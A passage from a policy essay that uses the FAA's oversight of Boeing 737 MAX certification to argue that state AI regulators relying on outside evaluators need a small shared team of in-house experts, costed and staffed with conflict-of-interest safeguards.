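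The FAA had also taken back Boeing's power to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA put more inspectors in the factory and capped production. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA.

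AI evaluators are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because the developer doesn't employ them. But an official who relies on their reports is in much the same position as the FAA was. If a developer changes a model after the evaluation, or leaves an alarming internal test out of the file, someone at the agency has to know enough to ask about it.

### How many experts of its own?

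A regulator could avoid this dependence by doing all the work itself, but that would be very expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking back all the work the agency delegated would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. For frontier AI, the state would also struggle to hire experts. Ordinary US federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year, and developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. The skills of those who do join may go out of date, because the newest models and methods are inside the companies.

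A small team would cost much less. Fifteen specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $4.5 million a year. They could not repeat the big evaluations, but they could read the safety case, notice that a survey's lowest answer option is "less than 50 percent", rescore a sample of transcripts and check whether the approved model is still the one in use. They would also know which outside expert to call when they could not answer a question themselves. An agency without such staff has to rely on the evaluator to judge its own work.

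California, New York and Illinois regulate almost the same companies under similar laws, so they could share one team and pay $1.5 million each. They could fill some posts with people on two-year loans from universities. Staff on loan from an evaluator should not judge that evaluator's work, and nobody should move straight from the team to a developer whose model they have just assessed.

In-house experts are no help if their managers ignore them. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled several of their own specialists, who thought the MAX's rudder cables lacked the required protection against debris from an exploding engine. The managers may have had good reasons, but a regulator should require managers to write down their reasons for overruling a specialist. The official who signs the approval should then receive the specialist's unedited objection.
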